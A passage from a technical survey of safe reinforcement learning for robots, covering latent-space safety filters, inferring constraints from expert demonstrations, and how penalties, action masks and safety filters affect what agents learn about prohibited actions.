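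Proxy value propagation has no separate label for failures, so it relies on the person acting well. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and report that poor human driving damages learning. None of their ablations removes the −1 labels alone, so the experiments don't show how much those labels contribute.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) spreads corrections forwards instead. When a person takes over, the software predicts the states the agent was heading for and trains the agent to prefer the person's action to its own, both in the present state and in the first several predicted ones. The agent thus learns what not to do in states it never entered. However, the person chose the action for the present state, and it may no longer be right in later ones, so the number of predicted states to include matters.

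### Reachability inside a learned model

The safety Bellman equation needs a failure label ℓ and a rule f for how the system moves. Nobody can easily write down either for a soft bag of sweets. The latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* learns both from recordings. (A safety filter is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces those it judges unsafe.) It works as follows:

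1. An encoder turns the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A second network predicts the next z from the current one and an action. Together they form a world model.
2. A classifier learns from labelled images to output a positive ℓ(z) for safe states and a negative one for failures.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm solves the discounted safety Bellman equation on futures that the world model imagines. This produces a value function V and a fallback policy that tries to keep V as high as possible.
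4. On the robot, the filter predicts the state that would follow each proposed action. If V there is at or below a threshold, the fallback policy acts instead.

Once the robot has some recorded failures, it can work out which earlier states were already hopeless without causing any more.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car driving at constant speed near a round obstacle, because the exact tube is known for this system. Working from images, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback policy kept the car out of the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where the exact solution could do so. A version with access to the car's true position succeeded from 246.

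In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. On one recorded failure, the classifier detected nothing until frame 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at frame 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced topplings from 36% to 20% and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. The researchers also tried a critic that estimates the risk of failure. At one threshold, the arm toppled blocks in 28% of attempts. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22%, but the arm then failed to finish 70% of its attempts.

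The test on a real robot used an open bag of Skittles. The researchers deliberately trained one policy on unsafe demonstrations, in which a person lifted a sealed bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 runs, and only a single sweet in 3 of those. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

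The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised these bags as similar objects, but the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. A label can therefore carry back incorrectly even when the classifier would recognise the failure.

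Gaps in the recorded actions cause a different error. When the world model for the simulated car had seen the car only go straight or turn left, the filter marked states as unsafe if escaping required a right turn. The maximum in the equation covers only the actions whose effects the model has learned, so the filter can mark a safe state as unsafe when every escape from it requires some other action. The opposite error, marking an unsafe state as safe, can occur when the model predicts an escape that isn't possible, such as the jump to a safe place that another world model predicted for its robot.

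### Hazards the latent state leaves out

None of this helps if the latent state omits the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested filters meant to make a robot lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax passed 72°C. A filter trained on ordinary colour images failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. One that also used infrared images prevented it every time.

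A classifier trained on the colour images had reached 87% accuracy, but only 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally. Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, compared with 80% for infrared. In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera images showed a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the model had estimated the chance of a spill at below 20%. With a touch sensor in the gripper, this happened only once.

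Even a hazard in plain view can go missing. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* tested three filters for a ball in a simulated maze, where only the camera showed the position of a block. All three accepted about 2% of hazardous actions overall:

| How the safety labels entered | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on top of an unchanged world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
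| Labels added to the world model's training | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on the labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, and it discarded information about the block even though the block was in its images. Its filter treated both scenes alike in all 600 pairs that differed only in where the block stood. The separate encoder was much better at telling such scenes apart, though more of its runs ended against a wall (6%, compared with 1% or less). These results come from one maze and one world model, but Tabbara and colleagues also found that adjusting the image encoder while training the filter substantially improved collision avoidance in their simulations. When safety labels influence what the encoder keeps, the safety Bellman equation can carry more information back to earlier states.

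### Choosing the prohibition at run time

A latent safety filter has one failure set built in, and a new prohibition means computing V again. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, make the failure set an input. The user shows the filter an image of something that must not happen, such as sweets in a particular part of a table, and the encoder turns it into a latent state z_c. The filter then uses

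ℓ(z; z_c) = −similarity(z, z_c)

in place of the classifier's output, so states that look more like the forbidden image get lower values. During training, the algorithm picks images at random from the world model's recordings and treats each in turn as the failure to avoid. It thereby learns one value function, V(z; z_c), for many possible prohibitions.

Raw similarity between latent states works badly for this because it reflects many things unrelated to the prohibition. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to make similarity depend on the relevant features, in this case the positions of objects. They set the threshold for "too similar" with conformal calibration, using pairs of images that a user would count as the same failure.

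In simulated driving with 50 different forbidden places, AnySafe classified 8% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4% for a filter trained for one fixed place. Without the extra network, AnySafe misclassified 48% of them. When the car started in a state from which it could stay safe, AnySafe's fallback policy kept it safe in 92% of cases, about the same as the fixed filter's 91%.

On a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, AnySafe kept the sweets at the required distance from the forbidden region more than 98% of the time. Each of the 30 runs used a different image to specify that region. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, could not cover all of the specified regions. When the image showed a place between two of the trained regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

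AnySafe can adapt only to images like those in its world model's recordings, so a user can change which part of a familiar table is off limits but can't introduce a new kind of hazard with a photograph. The extra network also needed 300 runs with labelled object positions.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, replaced the image with a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated task of moving a block past obstacles, their filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. They also deliberately steered the arm towards one of two objects. The arm hit the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one, which it was allowed to touch, in 74%. With objects that were new to the filter, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished the named object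 from the unnamed one.

They tested whether eleven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could also supply the failure labels for any sentence. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of failures, so they trained the filter on distances from the simulator instead.

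## Inferring prohibitions from demonstrations that obey them

A safety critic needs at least one labelled failure to work back from. Recordings of a careful expert contain none, because every state in them is safe. A learner can still infer prohibitions from them if it is given the expert's goal. For example, if a driver in a hurry takes a longer route, the shorter one is probably prohibited or unsafe.

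Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from behaviour that obeys it. It suits rules that people follow without stating them. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

### A shortcut the expert did not take

Suppose a robot moves on a grid of four rows and five columns, one cell up, down, left or right per step. It has to get from B1 to B5 in as few steps as possible. The straight route takes four steps, but an expert who knows which cells are forbidden takes six, going up to row A from B2 and coming back down at B4.

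| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ? | safe | safe | safe | ? |
| B | start | safe | forbidden | safe | goal |
| C | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| D | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Every route between these two cells has an even number of steps, so the straight route is the only one with fewer than six. The straight route must contain a forbidden cell, or the expert would have taken it. The expert crossed B2 and B4, so the forbidden cell is B3.

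The demonstration doesn't show whether the other 12 unvisited cells are safe, so 2¹² = 4,096 maps are still possible. There are also six-step routes through row C, so the expert's choice of row A is no evidence against row C. Any route through row D takes at least eight steps, so an expert would skip it whether or not it was safe.

The learner would have inferred less from a different six-step route. If the expert had gone up immediately, through A1, the straight route would contain two unvisited cells, B2 and B3, and the learner would know only that at least one of them is forbidden.

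*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) applied this reasoning by treating every route with a lower cost than the demonstrated one as unsafe. In one experiment, four demonstrations reduced the number of possible constraints from 256 to 3. In some problems, the number never falls to one because the expert has no reason, given the cost function, to go near certain cells.

The inference also depends on the expert being efficient. If the expert went through row A to look out of a window, the learner would prohibit B3 needlessly. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allows for some inefficiency by assuming that the probability of a permitted route is proportional to the exponential of its return. If a four-step and a six-step route were the only options, the expert would take the longer one 12% of the time. Forbidding the shorter one raises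 this to 100%, so the demonstration is evidence for the prohibition but not proof. But forbidding *any* route that the expert didn't take makes the demonstration more likely, so the method adds as few constraints as possible.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Nobody can list all the better routes in a large problem, so the learner has to search for them. Kim and colleagues set this up as a game with two players. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of some quantity f over a run with policy π. The task reward is r, the candidate constraint gives a cost c, and the expert's policy is π_E. The players take turns:

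1. The policy player finds the policy π with the highest J(π, r) for which J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c). It earns as much as it can while being at least as safe as the expert according to the current constraint.
2. The constraint player chooses the c that maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), averaged over all the policies found so far. This c penalises the policy player's behaviour as much as possible relative to the expert's.

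In the grid, the first policy has no constraint and takes the straight route, so the constraint player puts a cost on B3. The next policy takes one of the six-step routes. If that route goes through row C, the constraint player can still separate the policy from the expert by putting a cost on row C, which may be safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same alternation, which continues until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

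Kim and colleagues prove that training under at least one of the constraints found in this way produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint only slightly more. This excess tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof assumes that the learner knows the reward, that the true constraint is among the candidates, and that the policy player finds the best policy each time. It covers only the task that the expert demonstrated, so a robot with a new destination may need cells that the learned constraint unnecessarily forbids.

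This happens easily because many reinforcement learning algorithms reward varied behaviour, so their policies occasionally visit every cell they can reach. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every cell the expert did not visit.

The same paper's remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. If an expert on the grid also travels from C1 to C5 in a straight line, that trip shows that five more cells are safe and reduces the number of maps from 4,096 to 128. Identifying a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition that requires as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 80 for this grid. No policy may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must prevent each one from earning a higher reward.

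All of this requires a known reward, because without one the learner can't tell a forbidden shortcut from one the expert didn't want to take. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) avoids the problem with a method called CoCoRL, which restricts the agent to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. If the limit on expected cost is 10 and two demonstrated policies have expected costs of 4 and 10, choosing between them with a coin toss gives an expected cost of 7. Any mixture of policies that are within the limit is also within it, so the method guarantees safety in this sense. Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted to replaying old behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

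### Learning from safe and unlabelled states

The expert's states are all labelled safe, while the policy player's runs contain a mix of safe and forbidden states, all unlabelled. Statisticians call learning from this kind of data positive-unlabelled learning. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) uses one of its standard techniques.

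They first train a classifier to predict whether a recorded state came from a demonstration, which is a different question from whether it is safe. The *label frequency* f connects the two. It is the proportion of safe states in the combined data that carry a label. If every safe state has the same chance f of carrying one, then

Pr(labelled | s) = f × Pr(safe | s)

because forbidden states never carry a label. Dividing the classifier's output by f therefore gives the probability that the state is safe.

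Suppose f is 0.5 and the classifier outputs 0.1 for some patch of floor, meaning that 10 of every 100 recorded visits there came from demonstrations. Since about half of safe visits come from demonstrations, those 10 suggest about 20 safe visits. The estimated probability that the patch is safe is therefore 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so it is probably forbidden. An output of 0.3 becomes 0.6, so the patch is probably safe, although applying the usual threshold of 0.5 to the uncorrected output would have marked it as forbidden.

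The learner also has to find f. In a state that is certainly safe, the classifier's output should equal f, so one estimate of f is the highest output on any demonstrated state. Peng and Billard instead tuned f by hand in their experiments.

The method fails when experts visit only the safe states that yield high reward. Suppose row C is safe, but the expert always uses row A while the learner's policy sometimes uses row C. The classifier correctly outputs 0 for row C, since no visit there came from a demonstration. Dividing 0 by f gives 0, so the method forbids the row whatever the value of f. A similar problem occurs in a safe region that the expert rarely visits. If only 5 of 100 visits there are the expert's and f is 0.5, the estimate is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

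The rescaling therefore works only if the expert and the policy visit safe states in similar proportions. The proportions are roughly similar in one of Peng and Billard's tests, where a robot is rewarded for following a wide circle but must stay between two walls that cut across it. They are similar because both the expert and the policy follow the circle wherever it lies between the walls.

Two additions to the method address other weaknesses of the game. The first is a filter that discards the policy's runs unless they earn at least as much as the demonstration. In two of the three tests they had to earn 5% more, and with such a margin a tie like the one between rows A and C would not count as evidence. The second is a memory of the states that look most clearly forbidden in each round, and the network keeps training on them. Without this memory, the network's output in a forbidden area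 can drift back to "safe" once the policy has learned to avoid the area, because new runs contain no data from it.

### Picking out the reliable hazards first

*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, a later paper by the same two researchers, drops the assumption of equal label chances as unrealistic in many environments. Its method, PUCL, has two steps:

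1. It takes runs that earn more than the demonstrations and measures how far each of their states is from the nearest demonstrated ones. States beyond a chosen distance count as reliably forbidden.
2. It trains an ordinary classifier to separate these states from the demonstrated ones, and leaves out the unlabelled states in between.

Local generalisation lets an agent treat a state close to one labelled safe as nearly as safe. PUCL adds a rough converse, that a state is probably forbidden if it is on a rewarding route but far from every state labelled safe. Row C shows how this inference can fail, though requiring a higher reward excludes many such cases.

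In a simulated task where the robot had to infer a speed limit from 30 demonstrations, the policy trained with PUCL broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for maximum-entropy constraint learning. That earlier method counts every state the policy visits as evidence of a forbidden region.

PUCL errs mostly by forbidding safe points. In a task where a robot arm reached past tall cylinders, it recognised 94% of the forbidden points, but only 48% of the points it forbade were really forbidden. For every 6 forbidden points it missed, it forbade about 104 safe ones. The resulting policy was unsafe on fewer than 1% of steps, so its safety record alone would not show how much free space the constraint had ruled out.

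The results depend heavily on the distance threshold, which demonstrations can't determine. With a threshold of zero, the method forbids almost every state the expert did not visit, while a large threshold makes it miss hazards. For an 18-dimensional simulated robot, Peng and Billard set the threshold by guessing that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden. A team that couldn't make such a guess would need some labelled hazards to set the threshold, but it would be using demonstrations because it had none.

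### Which set the learner recovers

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, in an idealised version of the game, an inferred constraint marks the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. If the failure set is a tree that a driver must avoid hitting, the backward reachable tube is the larger set of states from which the driver can no longer avoid it.

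The first part of the proof compares an expert trying to avoid the failure set with one trying to avoid the whole tube. Failure is inevitable from inside the tube, so an expert who never fails never enters it. Avoiding the tube also means avoiding the failure set, which lies inside it. The two experts therefore have the same policies to choose from and choose the same one, so no number of demonstrations could show which set an expert was trying to avoid.

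To see what the game returns, let ρ₀(s) be how often an unconstrained learner visits state s, and ρ_E(s) how often the expert does.

1. Both receive a bonus for varied behaviour on top of the reward, so each does everything open to it with at least some small probability. For the unconstrained learner, ρ₀(s) is above zero in every state.
2. The expert must avoid failure, so ρ_E(s) is above zero everywhere outside the tube and exactly zero inside it.
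3. The classifier that best separates the two sets of visits is c(s) = log(ρ₀(s) / ρ_E(s)). It is finite outside the tube and infinite inside.

The states with an infinite score are exactly those in the tube. In the corridor with ice in cells 3 and 4 and a drop in cell 5, the expert never goes past cell 2, so the learner forbids cells 3, 4 and 5. The safety Bellman equation produced the same set from a label on the drop.

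The second step is a strong assumption. Real experts do not visit every safe state, and a safe state that the expert never entered also has ρ_E(s) = 0, which makes it indistinguishable by this measure from a state where failure is inevitable. Demonstrations of many tasks help, because the proof requires only that each safe state be visited by at least one expert.

To test the result, Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile car and one with much less control over its speed and steering, and gave each about 200 tasks around a circular obstacle. The constraints learned from the demonstrations resembled the tubes that a numerical solver computed. The agile car could turn away so fast that its tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which may be why their inferred constraints seemed to mark the failure set.

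In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) inferred a constraint from demonstrations, used it to label new simulated runs, and trained a safety filter on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same kind of filter on true labels.

| Simulated system | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Goals reached, inferred labels | Goals reached, true labels |
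|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 81% | 86% |
| Pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77% | 98% |

The inferred labels are almost as good as true ones for the first three systems and much worse for the quadrotor, which has six state variables. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that Yang and Sibai used to speed up training. Without the shortcut, quadrotor collisions fell to 9.3%. In the point-robot task, the constraint also forbade open areas far from the obstacle because the expert had never been there.

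### Moving the constraint to a system that moves differently

The tube depends on how the expert's system moves, so a constraint learned on one system may not suit another. Qadri and colleagues describe three cases.

A clumsier system can learn correct behaviour from a constraint inferred from an agile one, as long as training takes account of the clumsier system's own movement. The agile system's tube is about the same as the failure set, so the constraint forbids little more than the failures. On the dry floor, for example, an expert shows only that the drop is forbidden. A robot trained on ice with that constraint can learn to turn back in cell 2, but a filter that only checks whether the next cell is forbidden would let the robot slide off the edge.

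Transferring inferred prohibitions from a clumsy system to a more agile one makes the new system too cautious. A robot with spiked wheels would stay off cells 3 and 4, even if its destination was there, because an expert without spikes had to avoid them.

Qadri and colleagues also expect excess caution when a constraint is transferred from a moderately agile system to a clumsy one, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that the moderate system's tube lies inside the clumsy system's tube, so the clumsy system is already bound to fail from any state in the smaller tube. Forbidding those states therefore rules out no safe behavior. The clumsy system should do as well as it would with its own constraint, again provided that training takes future steps into account.

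One paper suggests learning a constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. In the corridor, the constraint from the dry floor forbids cell 5 and the one from the icy floor forbids cells 3, 4 and 5, so the combination forbids only cell 5, the drop. The paper does not test this idea. The obvious risk is that a hazard missing from any one constraint will also be missing from the combination.

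### Prohibitions that depend on what came before

Some rules can't be written as a set of forbidden states, such as a rule that a robot must keep out of the blue areas until it has visited a green one. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) replaces the constraint player with a genetic algorithm that searches over temporal logic formulas, which combine conditions on the state with words such as "always" and "until". The algorithm keeps the formulas that all the demonstrations satisfy and most of the learner's runs violate, recombines and mutates them, and favors shorter ones.

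The ILCL experiments tested whether the learned constraints still worked in new environments. The navigation areas were larger and arranged differently, the surface to be wiped was wavy, and the peg holes were tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, compared with at most 10 degrees in training. A run counted as a violation if it broke the true rule at any step. The five rival methods broke it in more than 85% of runs on every task, except that one method did better at wiping, partly because it often got stuck at the start. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it still broke the rule in 63% of runs on the tilted holes.

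Most of those violations were slight, and they were only partly due to the learned formula. In one navigation task, the true rule required the robot to stay 0.2 units from red areas, and the learned rule required 0.205. Among runs that obeyed the example formulas Cho and colleagues examined, an average of 8% broke the true rule. The policies often failed to obey the learned formula because training weighs the penalty for breaking it against reward. The comparison also favours ILCL, since the competing methods that infer constraints evaluate one state at a time and cannot represent "until".

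On a real robot arm, the constraint transferred to holes tilted at 90, 60 and −25 degrees, but the arm still had to learn how to satisfy it by training a new policy for four hours at each angle.

### Learning without unsafe data

The two-player game has an awkward requirement. The policy player has to try the forbidden shortcut, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, present a method that only imagines the shortcut. It works as follows:

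1. It learns a model of how the system moves, using only the expert's recorded steps.
2. It takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly at random, and uses the model to predict where they would lead.
3. It adds up the predicted reward and an estimate of the future reward from the final state. Without this estimate, a change could look good by grabbing reward now and ending up somewhere bad.
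4. If the total is higher than for the expert's own actions, it trains the constraint to mark the imagined stretch as forbidden.

The fourth step rests on a short proof. If the changed actions broke no constraint, the system could follow them, continue in the best permitted way, and earn more reward than the expert. That is impossible if the expert's run was the best permitted one, so at least one changed step must break the constraint. The proof requires a perfect expert, an exact model and exact estimates of future reward. It also doesn't identify which steps break the constraint. The method raises the average cost over the whole stretch, so it probably raises the cost of some harmless steps too.

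A second part of the training uses the demonstrations directly. If a small change to the expert's action would increase the reward, a constraint presumably prevents that change, so training adjusts the learned constraint to account for the reward the expert passed up.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned forbidden region by dividing the area it shares with the true one by the area covered by either. Their method scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.43 for the best rival, ICSDICE, which was also given recordings that might contain violations. On five simulated walking and running robots, the new method's policies had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those of ICSDICE. With a four-legged robot, 3 steps per thousand were unsafe, compared with 88 for ICSDICE.

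The method still needs a known, smooth reward function, and its model was trained only on safe movement. Small changes keep the predictions close to the recorded data but limit how far from the expert's path the method can detect hazards, so a forbidden cell in row D would remain unknown.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do not use an explicit constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. In states rated unlikely, a penalty largely replaces the task reward. Training also pushes the value of any action in those states down to at most the value of a matching step from the demonstrations. An unexplored shortcut should therefore not be valued above the expert's route, however much reward it offers.

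They tested it on four simulated tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. The demonstrators incurred no safety cost. The table includes VICRL, an earlier method that infers an explicit constraint.

| Task | Cost, no constraint | Cost, VICRL | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 49 | 63 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392 | 5 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
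| Press buttons | 299 | 35 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push a box | 245 | 56 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL cut the cost on every task, but its cost stayed far above the human demonstrators' zero, and on the last two tasks the agent achieved nothing useful. VICRL was at least as safe on three of the four tasks, though its rewards on the last two were even lower. The evidence for the value cap is weak. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the first task, the average cost fell from 34 to 29, but the cost varied much more between the three training runs.

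SafeQIL needs no recordings of unsafe behaviour, but the agent learns by acting in its environment, so it can take unsafe steps before it learns to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues' method learns its constraint entirely from the expert's recordings.

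## What the agent learns from penalties, masks and safety filters

Once a team has a set of prohibitions, it has to make the agent obey them during training. It can let the agent take prohibited actions and subtract a penalty from the reward each time. It can also use an action mask, which removes prohibited actions from the agent's options so that the agent never tries them. Or it can put a safety filter between the agent and the environment to replace any unsafe action the agent proposes.

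Penalties, masks and safety filters can each keep the agent safe in the labelled states. In an unlabelled state, no penalty applies, the mask removes no actions and the filter does not intervene, so the agent does whatever its policy makes most likely. Experiments that switch off a mask or filter after training give some idea of what the agent would do.

### How a penalty spreads

Many policies compute a score z for each action and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

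π(a | s) = exp(z_a(s)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(s))

Zabounidis and colleagues analyse the case where the score is z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a. The features φ(s) are a list of numbers that describe the state, w_a is a list of weights for action a, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the last hidden layer, which all the actions share.

Training by policy gradient makes an action more likely if it does better than the policy's average in a state, and less likely if it does worse. The difference is the action's advantage, A(s, a). Suppose action a does worse than average in every state the agent visits. One training step with learning rate η then changes its weights by

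Δw_a = −η × average of c(s) φ(s), where c(s) = π(a | s) × |A(s, a)|

and the average runs over the visited states. The same weights produce the action's score everywhere, so in a state s* that the agent has never visited, the score changes by

Δz_a(s*) = −η × average of c(s) (φ(s*) · φ(s))

For example, suppose there are four equally likely actions, η is 1, and the agent has visited one state, with features (1, 0). Action a has an advantage of −2 there, and the other three are equally good. Then c is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and action a's weights change by (−0.5, 0).

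| Features of the unvisited state | Dot product with the visited state | Change in the score of a | New probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), similar | 0.8 | −0.4 | 16% |
| (0, 1), orthogonal | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| (−1, 0), opposite | −1 | +0.5 | 39% |

A single step in one state cut the action's probability from 25% to 16% in a similar state and left it unchanged in a state that shares no features with the first.

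Over many steps the changes add up. If K is the total fall in the score of a at s*, and there are n actions that all start out equally likely, then

π(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n

The numerator of the softmax has shrunk by a factor of exp(−K). The denominator can't shrink to compensate, because the changes to all the action scores sum to zero at every step. If some scores fall, others rise, and since the exponential function curves upwards, the sum of the exponentials never drops below its starting value.

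With 43 actions and K = 5.4, the bound is 0.0045 / 43, or about 0.0001. An agent in s* would try the action about once in 10,000 visits, compared with once in 43 at the start of training.

The theorem has two conditions. First, action a must be invalid in every state the agent visits before reaching s*, and its value in those states must be lower than the best valid action's by some margin. Second, the features of s* must have a positive dot product with the average feature vector of the visited states, weighted by c(s). Many networks easily meet the second condition. If the last hidden layer uses rectified linear units, which never output a negative number, the dot product of two states' features is never negative, and it is zero only if no unit is active in both states.

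Designers often use entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for keeping the policy varied. The bonus guarantees that an action's probability never falls below exp(−r / (β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest possible reward, β is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. The paper uses β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 for two of its three network designs. With those values and a largest reward of 1, the guaranteed minimum is exp(−10,000), which is too small to help in practice.

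### Stairs and doors that the agent stops trying

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. One of them, "descend", works only when the player is on a ladder down and has killed eight monsters on that floor. Most of the game's invalid actions are just useless, like "descend" away from a ladder, but walking into lava also counts as invalid. Craftax doesn't penalize useless actions, but they waste a turn, which makes them worse than useful ones. An explicit penalty would widen that gap, so it would presumably speed up the suppression.

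Without a mask, the probability of choosing "descend" on a ladder fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. The probability recovered only after the agent had stood on ladders often enough to relearn the action's value. After a billion frames, the agent scored 43.9, close to the 45.6 scored by an agent trained with a mask.

In MiniHack Corridor-5, where the agent has to get through a row of rooms, the probability of choosing "open door" next to a closed door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. The agent with a mask reached the full return after 63% of its training, and the agent without one after 84%.

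### Would the spread also cover unlabelled hazards?

All of these measurements concern valid actions, so in safety terms they show needless prohibitions. The paper does not test whether the same spread would also suppress unsafe actions nobody has labelled, but the derivation supports that inference. It uses the features of s* but not the fact that the action is valid there, so the bound is the same if the action is a hazard.

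Suppose each of the 200 floor cells has two features, its numbers for wet and signed. A penalty for driving onto a wet cell with a sign, features (1, 1), lowers the score of "drive on" equally for wet cells without a sign and dry cells with one, but doesn't change it for dry cells without a sign. The robot therefore starts to avoid the 10 unsigned hazards and the 5 harmless signs together, much as if it had learned "avoid cells that are wet or have a sign". Only the one-step calculation carries over to this example. The theorem does not apply, because driving on is the right action in most of the cells the robot visits.

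This protection may not last. "Descend" recovered because it brought reward once the agent reached the ladders. An unlabelled hazard carries no penalty, so if a wet cell without a sign is on a shortcut, a robot that crosses it a few times gets only the benefit of the shorter route, and the score for crossing it rises again. Reward undoes the suppression of any action that leads to it, whether or not the action is safe. The suppression is most likely to persist in states the agent rarely reaches, or where the unsafe action brings no reward.

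### Why a masked agent learns no prohibition

A mask replaces the score of a prohibited action with a huge negative number before the softmax. Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* with four actions whose scores are equal. Suppose the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient for the four scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the third action is masked, the gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so this step teaches the policy nothing about the third action.

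Masks prevent suppression because a prohibited action's score doesn't fall in the states where the mask applies, so no decrease can spread to the states where the action is needed. But the policy also doesn't learn to avoid the action.

Shared parameters make this worse. Training raises the score of "descend" on ladders, where it is very useful, and this also raises its score in similar states. Zabounidis and colleagues found that their masked agent's own policy gave "descend" a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid. The mask hid this preference throughout training. If a safety mask covers only the labelled states, an action that is useful in some of them could become likely in an unlabelled state where it is dangerous.

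Huang and Ontañón had already tested what happens when the mask is removed. Their agent gathered resources in a small strategy game, where each move starts with choosing a square that contains one of the agent's own units. The penalty agents in the table lost 0.01 for each invalid action, the penalty that gave the best results of those tried.

| Map | Return with mask | Return after removing the mask | Invalid choices per episode after removal | Return, penalty agent | Invalid choices, penalty agent |
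|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 | 0 |

An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so on the larger maps the agent without its mask spent most of its moves on squares it could not use. It still gathered some resources because an invalid choice in this game only wastes time. This behavior would be far more serious if each invalid choice caused a collision.

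The penalty agents learned to avoid invalid choices almost perfectly but, except on the smallest map, learned hardly anything else. On the largest map, a random choice of square is valid only 0.3% of the time, so an untrained agent collects many penalties before its first reward. Huang and Ontañón suggest that large penalties discourage exploration. The later work on suppression offers a more specific explanation, that penalties also lower the scores of choices the agent will need.

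### Teaching the agent to predict its mask

Zabounidis and colleagues propose feasibility classification as a way to get the benefits of both. The agent trains with the true mask, but its network has an extra output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid. Training minimises

L = L_policy + λ L_classifier

with λ = 10 in the main experiments. Both parts use the same encoder (the layers that turn observations into features), so learning to predict validity also makes the features of valid and invalid states less alike. Their correlation fell from about 0.8 to about 0.4. After training, the predicted mask can replace the true one.

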